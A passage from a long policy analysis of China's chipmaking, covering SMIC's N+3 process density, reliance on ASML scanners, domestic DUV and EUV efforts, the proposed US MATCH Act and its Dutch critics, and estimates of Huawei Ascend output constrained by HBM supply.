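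These ratios don't carry over directly to the Ascend 950. An AI chip gets its speed from many arithmetic units working in parallel, so each can run slowly and at low voltage. But both products use the same N+3 transistors, and Huawei can't remove their power disadvantage just by adding more.

### Why finer wires don't beat Intel 18A

SMIC's metal pitch is about 10% smaller than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A, Intel's most advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner raised the comparison with 18A in their headline, but they call it cherry-picked. 18A supports a 32 nm pitch, but Panther Lake mostly uses larger, faster cells that don't need it.

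This pitch is for M0, a layer that only connects parts within a cell. In N+3, M0 also carries power on 55 nm wide wires along the top and bottom of every cell, so the signal wires have to fit in the remaining space. Intel moved the power wires to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front and lets Intel space its M0 wires further apart without making its cells larger.

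Intel's 18A is denser than SMIC's N+3, even though its wires are spaced farther apart. Its faster cells reach about 164 MTr/mm², 44% more than N+3, and N+3 is 38% less dense than Intel's densest cells. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* reports that 18A is also considerably more efficient and uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side and controls the current better than in a fin transistor. SMIC's fine wires make up for features it lacks, but they are costly to make.

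### Whether N+3 is a 5 nm process

People were calling SMIC's N+3 process "5 nm" before any lab had measured it. On 2 June 2025, Hutcheson (2025) wrote in *The Chip Insider®– Huawei announces 5nm* that Huawei had reached 5 nm capability a quarter earlier than he had predicted, but he questioned how equivalent it was to Western 5 nm. Later that month, TechInsights reported that the new laptop chip used N+2 rather than N+3, which it still called SMIC's 5 nm process.

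TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030 and described its N+3 process as "significantly less scaled" than the commercial 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching 5 nm-class technology. Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 a third-generation 7 nm process, and heise online considers it most comparable to improved 7 nm processes.

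SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimeter, almost exactly halfway between SMIC's first 7 nm-class process (89 million) and TSMC's N5 (about 138 million). SMIC would have to fit 22% more transistors into the same area to match N5, so "5 nm" overstates what it has achieved. "6 nm" would be the fairest label, because N+3's dimensions closely match those of N6.

How far SMIC lags depends on what you compare. After Ahmad and Wagner's article, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– Can’t forecast?* put the gap at six years, up from four in 2023, and mocked the idea that N+3 was a significant advance. SemiAnalysis, which published the teardown, had just opened its lab to compete with TechInsights, so neither firm is a neutral judge of the other's work. But the manufacturing gap has probably widened. TSMC and Samsung have run 5 nm processes in production since 2020, and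 SMIC still had not matched them five years later.

Bernstein analysts, in a report cited by IT之家, think the Kirin 9050 Pro has narrowed the gap between Huawei's phone chips and Apple's from about four years to three. Both estimates can be right, because Bernstein is judging finished chips, which Huawei can improve through design and stacking while SMIC's process stays the same.

### What could follow N+3

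SMIC has not announced an N+4 or N+5. Ahmad and Wagner worked out what they might look like from the dimensions of N+3 and techniques other companies have used. For N+4, SMIC could cut the number of M0 wires in a cell from five to four, move the two types of transistor closer together, and reduce the gate pitch to 54 nm, which Intel managed without EUV. A cell would then be 198 nm tall, and N+4 would be about as dense as TSMC's N5.

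Shorter cells would also need tighter wiring in the layers above. The M2 pitch would have to shrink to about 35 nm, which is too fine for SADP. The M1 pitch would shrink to 36 nm if SMIC kept three wires over every two gates, and that would probably need SAQP too. N+3 uses SAQP on only one metal layer, so N+4 might need it on three. These pitches are looser than the 28 nm in SiCarrier's patent, so the difficulty would be repeating SAQP without losing too many dies rather than printing finer lines.

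N+4 would be about 22% denser than N+3, the same gain as from N+2 to N+3, but Ahmad and Wagner expect it to take longer. N+3 phones went on sale about 27 months after the first N+2 phone, so if N+4 takes longer than that, N+4 phones will not go on sale before spring 2028.

N+5 would supply power from the back of the wafer, as Intel's 18A does. This would free space on the front, so cells could shrink to 170 nm tall while the M0 pitch widened to about 34 nm. The density would match 18A's faster cells. But SMIC would have to thin the wafer and align new contacts from the back, and Ahmad and Wagner expect the process to cost much more than other companies' processes of similar density. Further gains from shrinking the gate pitch would be hard to achieve, because 48 nm has been the practical limit even with EUV.

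The formula matches the projected densities, but that isn't evidence that SMIC can build either process, because any foundry that could make cells of those dimensions would get the same densities. Some forecasts about SMIC have also been too pessimistic, and others too optimistic. In 2022, TechInsights warned that the lack of EUV and advanced design software might keep the company from going beyond 7 nm, but its N+3 process has since done so. Jones, also in 2022, thought SMIC might match the pitches of TSMC's original 7 nm process by 2023, but its gate pitch did not do so until late 2025.

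### What a teardown can't show

Teardowns can't measure yield, because labs buy only chips that worked and never see the dies that SMIC threw away. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested, expected N+3 to have "significant yield challenges", but he based that judgement on its dimensions. Core counts may be a clue to yield. Tom's Hardware reports that the plain Kirin 9030 has 12 cores and the Pro version 14. Huawei may be selling dies with faulty cores as the cheaper model, or it may just want two models at different prices.

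Teardowns can't show production volume for a similar reason. A phone in a shop proves that SMIC produced enough good dies for a product launch, but the die would look the same whether the line ran 2,000 or 20,000 wafers a month. Cost is slightly easier to estimate because TechInsights has reconstructed the set of masks for N+3, and the mask count can be used in a cost model. The estimate would also require the yield and the prices of SMIC's equipment.

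Teardowns also date a process imprecisely, because a chip already on sale can't show what the fab has started making since. In June 2025, TechInsights correctly identified N+2 in the laptop chip and concluded that SMIC had probably not yet reached a 5 nm-equivalent process that it could produce at scale. One of the Mate 80 phones that Ahmad and Wagner opened had memory packaged in the 45th week of 2025. If N+3 wafers take about six months to make, as J.P. Morgan estimated for the Ascend 910C, SMIC had probably started making that phone's processor before TechInsights published its conclusion.

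A teardown also can't identify the machines that made the chip. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, a set of answers from TechInsights in 2022, Abt says that the firm's analysis reveals structures, materials and dimensions but not which tools a fab used. For example, TSMC makes some layers of its N6 chips with EUV, yet Ahmad and Wagner could tell only that the layers they examined were consistent with double patterning, and they did not assign any layer to a particular wavelength. The dimensions of N+3 fit DUV multipatterning, but the evidence that SMIC has no EUV scanner comes from ASML's delivery record and Dutch export licences. A cross-section can't show whether SMIC used an etching machine from Lam Research or from its Chinese competitor AMEC, or whether SMIC could replace the machine if it broke.

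## Chipmaking tools bought, serviced and built at home

Since teardowns can't identify a fab's machines, analysts rely on sales figures, corporate records and people who work on Chinese equipment projects. This evidence suggests that SMIC still prints its advanced chips on ASML scanners and needs outside parts and engineers to keep them accurate. A Chinese company has begun building immersion scanners, but only a few, and a Chinese EUV prototype has not yet made a working chip. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to exploit this dependence on outside suppliers by restricting both new machines and service for old ones.

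### What China bought before the rules caught up

The most important ASML scanners here are the NXT:1980 class, which can print a 76 nm pitch with overlay good enough for a 7 nm process. ASML could ship them to China without a Dutch licence until September 2024, almost two years after the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022. Japan followed the American rules after nine months, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's newer immersion models after eleven.

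Chinese fabs also had advance warning. The Dutch government announced its first licensing rule in March 2023, six months before it took effect, and ASML could then use licences it already held until the end of the year. In ASML's quarterly results, China's share of machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. The share was 49% in each of the first two quarters of 2024 and fell to 27% in the last quarter, after the Dutch had begun to require licences for the NXT:1980 class.

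Stockpiling was only part of the cause. ASML said it was catching up on Chinese orders from earlier years, when it had too few machines for everyone, while customers elsewhere were postponing deliveries. Those postponements would raise China's share of sales even if sales to China stayed flat. Many of the scanners also went to fabs that make older kinds of chip, which the rules largely did not restrict.

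China's share of ASML's net sales has since fallen, to roughly 16% in the first half of 2026, according to Potkin's Reuters report *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. But Chinese chipmakers still have the machines they bought earlier. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to a Washington think tank, says they have imported hundreds of older DUV machines.

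That is probably far more than SMIC needs for advanced chips. A 7 nm chip was once predicted to need 34 exposures per wafer. At that number, a scanner that runs at its rated speed 85% of the time finishes about 5,000 wafers a month, so four could process 20,000. SMIC might need more than four, because N+3 may well take more exposures and fabs don't keep every scanner at its rated speed, but even a dozen would be a small part of the fleet.

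If so, a ban on new immersion scanners would not reduce SMIC's output of AI chips soon. By the same calculation, a general shortage of scanners is unlikely to explain why SMIC reportedly takes six months to process a wafer. A shortage of the most accurate scanners is a more plausible cause, because only some machines in a mixed fleet can print the tightest layers, and wafers that must return to the same machine have to queue for it.

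### Parts and service

A scanner moves the wafer several times a second and has to place each exposure within a few nanometres of the one before. Its laser, water system and moving stages wear out, and its calibration drifts. FDD Action says that DUV machines need constant servicing from the engineers who build them, and that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. The group was arguing for the MATCH Act, so it may overstate how quickly that would happen.

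Losing service would first affect the chips that need the tightest alignment. If an unserviced scanner's overlay error rose from 1.6 nm to 4 nm, it would exceed even the 3.5 nm that ASML allows for a 7 nm process. The scanner could no longer print SMIC's densest layers, but it could still print coarser layers and the simpler chips used in cars and appliances. The loss would therefore hurt Chinese AI chips more than the rest of the country's chip production.

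Chinese fabs would have some ways to cope. If SMIC needs only a few of the country's hundreds of scanners for its tightest layers, it could strip others for parts. Software updates and fine calibration would be harder to replace because they depend on knowledge that ASML keeps to itself.

Chinese fabs have already lost some foreign support. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help advanced ones in person, and SMIC still brought its N+3 process into production. But ASML could send engineers of other nationalities, so SMIC's progress is weak evidence of how it would manage with no service at all.

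### A Chinese immersion scanner

SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner since at least September 2025. The Financial Times reported that month that the machine came from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up affiliated with SiCarrier, and that most of its parts were Chinese but some were still imported.

In July 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. The first would go to SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry. A day later, Potkin identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, an older Shanghai scanner maker.

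Corporate filings show that Aishengna was established in August 2023 and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. It has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and two state-owned shareholders. The information about the machines, however, comes entirely from unnamed people. Neither the toolmakers nor the three chipmakers answered Reuters' questions.

Potkin's source said the scanner still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has disclosed nothing about its operations, so the scanner's overlay error and speed are unknown. J.P. Morgan's analysts said after the news broke that a scanner's value in a factory depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of runs.

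Sharpness is probably easier to match than placement accuracy. A sharp exposure that is 5 nm out of place would ruin the cuts in N+3's tightest wiring and is acceptable only on undemanding layers. SMIC could still benefit from a mediocre scanner by using it for those layers and keeping ASML's machines for the rest.

Aishengna's plans look tiny next to ASML's shipments of more than a hundred immersion scanners a year, but larger relative to the needs of advanced logic. If the 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 matched ASML's speed and had 85% uptime, they could process about 125,000 wafers a month at 34 exposures each. At half the speed and half the uptime, they could still process about 30,000. For AI chips, the machines' accuracy and reliability matter more than how many Aishengna builds.

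Even an all-Chinese scanner would need foreign photoresist. Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the kind used in immersion scanners, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Most of the rest comes from Japan. Photoresist keeps for only months, so fabs can't stockpile it as they did scanners.

### The EUV prototype

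Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), also published as Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, gave the first detailed account of a Chinese EUV machine. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. Chinese authorities did not comment. ASML said that replicating its technology was "no small feat" and that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

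ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor because its builders made it many times larger to increase its power. It works on the same principle as ASML's machines, in which a laser hits molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light.

The optics are the main weakness. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the scanner has to steer it with mirrors, and even very good mirrors reflect only about 70% of it. Light in a commercial machine is reflected roughly eleven times, which leaves about 2% of it (0.7¹¹). If each mirror reflected 65%, less than 1% would be left, and each exposure would take more than twice as long. The mirrors also have to be almost perfectly smooth, or the image blurs. The German company Carl Zeiss makes them for ASML, and the people who spoke to Reuters said Chinese researchers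 had struggled to obtain anything similar.

Many of the prototype's other parts are foreign too. The project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the buyer's identity. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources. Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Salvaged parts may be enough for a single prototype, but a fab would need a steady supply of identical parts.

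Forecasts of when these machines will matter vary widely, partly because they refer to different milestones. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) cites a June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Chinese immersion scanners will reach commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. The latest date is in James's headline.

| Scanner | Milestone | Date | Who gives it |
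|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | First deliveries to chipmakers | 2026 | The Information |
| Immersion DUV | Commercial scale | Mid-2030s | AI Futures Project |
| Immersion DUV | First viable machine for 7 nm | By 2038 | James |
| EUV | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | Chinese government's goal |
| EUV | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | People close to the project |
| EUV | Matching the West on chips | About 2035 | Analysts, according to Reuters |

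The five machines in the July news still need testing, so they are not production at commercial scale, although ChinaTechNews treats the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) uses the phrase "limited commercial deployment", which is closer to what the evidence supports. For EUV, even the earliest date is for working chips, and volume production would come later. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed only in 2019. The same 18-year gap would take China to 2043. China should be faster, because its engineers know the design works and have parts to study, and it has hired people who helped build the original.

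### What the MATCH Act would do

As introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would have officials list equipment that China and other "countries of concern" can't yet make in high volume and at a quality close to the market leader's. The list would have to include every DUV immersion scanner, whatever its overlay, and tools for etching and filling through-silicon vias, the vertical connections inside an HBM stack. Suppliers could not send any of this equipment to China, except to existing plants that foreign companies own and run.

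The rules would be stricter for particular factories, including every Chinese fab that makes advanced chips and any plant belonging to SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong or the flash memory maker YMTC. They would also be stricter for Chinese toolmakers, so the bill would block foreign parts for the Aishengna scanner as well as foreign scanners for SMIC. Officials would refuse licences for almost any equipment going to these sites, and for servicing what is already there. The bill's definition of servicing covers repairs, remote work, calibration, software updates, training, troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practice.

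Under the MATCH Act, allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and officials could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. If allies didn't adopt them, the US would claim jurisdiction over the equipment by restricting the American parts inside it or by applying the foreign direct product rule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron both depend on American technology, and that the US could fine them, seize assets or cut them off from that technology if they disobeyed. The law would expire after five years.

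If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027, and an extension could last until 28 August. Chinese fabs would have a strong reason to buy as much as possible before the deadline, as they did in 2023. To guard against this, the bill requires officials who want the extension to tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the three bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 6 December, the MATCH Act is close to passing but is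 not law.

Negotiators have also softened the servicing clause. Faisal writes that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. The April text already provided for licences but required officials to refuse them, so the change probably lets officials approve them. If they rarely did, the effect on SMIC would be much the same as under a ban.

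### The case for the bill and the Dutch objections

Supporters of the MATCH Act say the current rules punish American toolmakers without stopping China, because Chinese fabs can buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron what they can't buy from Applied Materials or Lam Research. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* argues for applying the same controls to American and allied companies. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the bill would slow Chinese chipmaking. The case for the bill's servicing clause is stronger on that point. China already seems to have more immersion scanners than SMIC needs for its advanced chips, so a ban on new ones comes late, but the existing machines still need maintenance.

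The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said it would hurt American interests too (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). By 5 December, he had announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

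According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, and ASML has told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China. The MATCH Act also raises a sovereignty objection, because it would let Washington decide which Dutch machines a Dutch company may repair. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the bill's breadth and diplomatic approach raise serious questions for European allies. If the Dutch resisted, the US would have to enforce the rules against a company that American chipmakers depend on for their EUV scanners.

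A servicing ban could also backfire by encouraging Chinese chipmakers to take ASML's machines apart and study them. While ASML maintains a scanner, the machine earns its owner money, and opening it might mean losing ASML's support. Without service, the scanner gradually becomes less useful for making chips, so its owner has less to lose by dismantling it.

A ban would give Chinese engineers more and newer machines to study, which might help the DUV programme somewhat, but this drawback is probably small. China already has machines its engineers can examine. Around 100 recent graduates are taking apart and reassembling components from DUV and EUV machines, according to Potkin, and auctions in China were selling older ASML equipment as recently as October 2025. Copying a part also requires the ability to manufacture it, and the EUV project had trouble with its optics even though it had salvaged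 ASML components.

### Do the controls create their own substitutes?

Some critics think the controls have done more to build China's equipment industry than Beijing could have done alone. IO+'s *China's all or nothing race for chip independence* (2025) says the blockade spurred the EUV project. The dates fit that claim. China began aggressively recruiting overseas chip experts in 2019, the year the Dutch government let SMIC's EUV licence lapse. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, a few weeks before the Dutch began requiring export licences for immersion scanners.

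Export controls could plausibly speed up Chinese toolmaking. A new toolmaker improves by having customers run thousands of wafers through a flawed machine and report what goes wrong. Few fabs will do that if they can buy a better machine from ASML, but controls give them a reason to. The Commerce Department has conceded that its rules may create an opening for Chinese suppliers. Killian (2026) suggests in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* that the Aishengna scanner could be the start of a second semiconductor supply chain.

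The usual reply is that China would have built its own chipmaking tools anyway. In 2015, four years before the EUV block, its *Made in China 2025* plan set targets for domestic production. One of Reuters' sources said the aim was to make advanced chips entirely on Chinese machines, and unrestricted sales from ASML would not have met that aim. Selling machines also helps China copy them, since its EUV prototype contains parts from old ASML scanners. Three people told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

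Both sides are probably right, but about different tools. Chinese companies such as AMEC already sell etching and deposition machines to Chinese fabs, so restricting American ones gives a nearly ready competitor more customers and delays China only a little. But EUV machines have been blocked since 2019, and the Chinese government's own target for making working chips with its prototype is 2028. Even if the controls sped up China's EUV development by several years, they will have kept SMIC without EUV for at least nine years.

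Immersion scanners fall somewhere in between, and the MATCH Act could make the argument about substitutes matter much more for them. SMIC can now test Aishengna's machines while relying on ASML's. Without ASML's service, it would have to depend on Chinese machines and repairs much sooner. If the Aishengna scanner is as far behind as Potkin's source says, SMIC would face several years of lower yields on its densest chips. If it is nearly good enough, the United States would have damaged ASML and its own relations with the Netherlands for a short delay. The best evidence would be the scanner's overlay error and how many wafers it processes between breakdowns, which SMIC should know well before anyone outside China does.

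## How many AI chips are being made

Teardowns and equipment records can show what SMIC is able to make, but not how many AI chips reach Chinese customers. Analysts estimate that number from wafers, yields and memory supplies, and their estimates are the most direct test of whether the controls limit China's chip supply. Recent estimates put Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 Ascend chips, many of them built with foreign parts that are now running out.

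### Building an estimate

An estimate starts with two calculations, one for logic and one for memory:

chips from logic = wafers × sets of working dies per wafer × packaging yield

chips from memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

The smaller result is the number of chips a company can finish. Suppose SMIC allocates 5,000 wafers a month, or 60,000 a year, to Huawei's Ascend 950. At the defect density assumed earlier, each wafer yields 41 pairs of working dies, for a total of 2.46 million pairs a year. If three in four packages survive assembly, as industry sources reported for the older 910C, Huawei gets about 1.8 million chips.

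Suppose Huawei can buy 2 million Chinese-made HBM stacks, the number SemiAnalysis expected the memory maker CXMT to produce in 2026. The 950DT, the version of the chip with HBM, uses four stacks, so that is enough for 500,000 packages, of which 375,000 would work. Memory therefore limits production, and Huawei needs only about 1,000 of its 5,000 wafers a month. Even if only one die in five worked, 3,000 wafers a month would be enough.

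The inputs to these estimates vary in quality. Teardown labs have measured some of the dies, but the yields come from leaks, and the wafer and memory stack counts come from analysts who follow the supply chain. An error in whichever count limits production changes the estimate proportionally, while an error in the other may make no difference.

### SMIC's capacity

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and finer processes would reach 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative. AI chips need only a small part of that capacity. At the yields in the example, the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 5,900 wafers a month, even if SMIC made every die. Ten million Kirin phone processors would take about 2,300 more.

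Huawei is also building its own fabs. SemiAnalysis reports that the company spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, the toolmaker with the 28 nm patent, had raised $2.8 billion for fabs staffed by Huawei employees. Some reports suggested that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026, and Huawei and SMIC were working together on yields and the next process.

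There is little public evidence of that output so far. In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry, although a fab that serves only Huawei might not count as a foundry. Laboratories have traced Huawei's recent phone processors to SMIC's processes, but a Huawei fab running the same process would probably produce chips that look the same in cross-section.

Other accounts describe logic as scarce. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Sinolytics' *Chinese GPU industry* says that the state reportedly coordinates who gets advanced capacity, with Huawei first in line.

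These accounts are hard to reconcile with 60,000 wafers a month, unless SMIC's capacity or yields are well below the estimates. The total also covers several process generations, and SMIC may run far fewer wafers on N+3, which the Ascend 950 needs, than on N+2. If SMIC gives Huawei priority, Huawei could have enough logic chips to use all its memory while a smaller designer has memory but no wafers.

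Even with unlimited memory, SMIC's capacity would keep Huawei behind Nvidia. If all 60,000 wafers a month went to the Ascend 950, with none left for phone chips, and every line could run N+3 at good yields, Huawei would make about 22 million chips a year, or 11 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly half of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026.

### The dies from TSMC

Much of Huawei's past output did not depend on SMIC. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC-made Ascend dies in violation of the export controls. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two.

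That was enough to cover almost everything Huawei shipped over two years. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the chips for both years needed about 2 million working dies, or 2.6 million if a quarter of the packages failed. A teardown described by Epoch AI found TSMC logic dies in the 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

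The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) raises the possibility that TSMC made nearly all the 910B and 910C dies and SMIC few or none. Its evidence is that the Ascend 950, which depends on SMIC, has lower peak arithmetic performance than the 910C. But Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, so the 950's lower performance doesn't prove that SMIC made none of the larger dies. Reports that SMIC reached a 40% yield on the 910C also suggest that it made some.

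Either way, the 2025 total is a poor measure of what China can make unaided. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up the TSMC dies by about June 2026. It forecast that SMIC could then supply enough logic dies, but that Huawei would be short of memory.

### Why HBM is hard to make

HBM starts as wafers of ordinary DRAM. The factory etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias. It then glues each wafer to a carrier and grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres. After cutting out the dies, it stacks eight or twelve of them and joins them with tiny solder bumps.

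A stack works only if every layer and joint works. If each layer has a 95.6% chance of success, an eight-layer stack has a yield of 0.956⁸, or about 70%. If the chance falls to 84%, the yield falls to about 25%.

Two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that 20% to 30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). HBM3E is the generation of high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. If the figures refer to finished eight-layer stacks, CXMT could more than double its output from the same wafers by raising the success rate of each layer by about 12 percentage points.

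CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier. But SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron took essentially all HBM revenue. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. On 28 October 2026, a source told Reuters that limited production would begin within two months.

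According to one of the sources, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in testing. The 950DT needs 1,000 GB/s from each of its four memory stacks to reach its bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. Four ordinary HBM3 stacks, at about 820 GB/s each, would provide about 3,300 GB/s.

Export controls slow CXMT but do not stop it. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that the company had stockpiled years' worth of tools, could still buy equipment for through-silicon vias from Japanese suppliers, and could use older bonding machines at lower speed. CXMT was not on the Entity List at the time. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu were also learning to stack memory, so controls on CXMT alone would miss part of the supply chain.

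Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis' figures, projects that CXMT's wafer starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The 2026 figure is less than 9% of CXMT's DRAM capacity, so the company could convert much more of it to HBM. But CXMT only reaches 30,000 a month in December 2026, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend, so one started in August 2026 counts towards 2027 output. Together, the gradual increase and the delay cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

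### The stockpile

Chinese companies filled the gap with foreign HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that they acquired 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. About 7 million arrived in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. The 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI works out how much of this was left for 2026:

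1. Thirteen million stacks of 16 GB hold 208 million GB. If 80% went to Huawei, it had about 166 million GB.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. If 80% of packages survived, these chips used up about 122 million GB.
3. The remaining 45 million GB, at the same packaging yield, is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

The result is sensitive to its inputs because it is the difference between two large numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, only about 150,000 chips' worth would be left.

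Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips to account for smuggled HBM. It assumes this HBM went into 910Cs in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026. It estimates the amount from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The estimate may be too high. Sources told Reuters that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels, and the same revenue would then represent less memory.

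### A chip without HBM

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 950PR uses no HBM and that its memory is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops. Trade press has described the memory as in-house HBM, but a purported photograph of the package shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. CXMT could hardly make HBM in early 2026, when the 950PR was already in mass production, but it was producing LPDDR in meaningful amounts.

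The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but half the bandwidth, at 1,600 GB/s. The 950DT comes in versions with 96 or 144 GB. Both versions are listed at 4,000 GB/s, so the smaller one probably has four memory stacks of eight layers each instead of twelve. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship the 96 GB version in 2026 because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-layer stacks.

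Huawei thus reserves HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for writing answers, and uses slower memory in the 950PR, which is meant for reading prompts. In 2025, SemiAnalysis judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models that use reinforcement learning and for serving models at scale. That may be right for a chip that has to do everything. But Nvidia also sells a chip without HBM, the RTX Pro 6000, which has the same memory bandwidth and peak 4-bit arithmetic speed as the 950PR.

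Epoch AI saw no sign in the memory specifications on Huawei's roadmap that the company would use cheaper memory again. In September 2026, though, Huawei announced two versions of its next chip. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960PR also uses cheaper memory, HBM will limit Huawei's chip output less than the forecasts assume.

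### Two forecasts for 2026

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. It expected CXMT's memory to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, nearly double the 2025 figure. The table shows where those chips come from, with H100-equivalents calculated from each chip's peak performance.

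| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, including what smuggling saved in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The forecasts have similar estimates for Chinese HBM, which supports 240,000 chips in one and 250,000 to 300,000 in the other. These estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures for CXMT from SemiAnalysis. The 950PR accounts for 60% of the 1.26 million chips that Epoch AI adds, and foreign HBM accounts for the rest.

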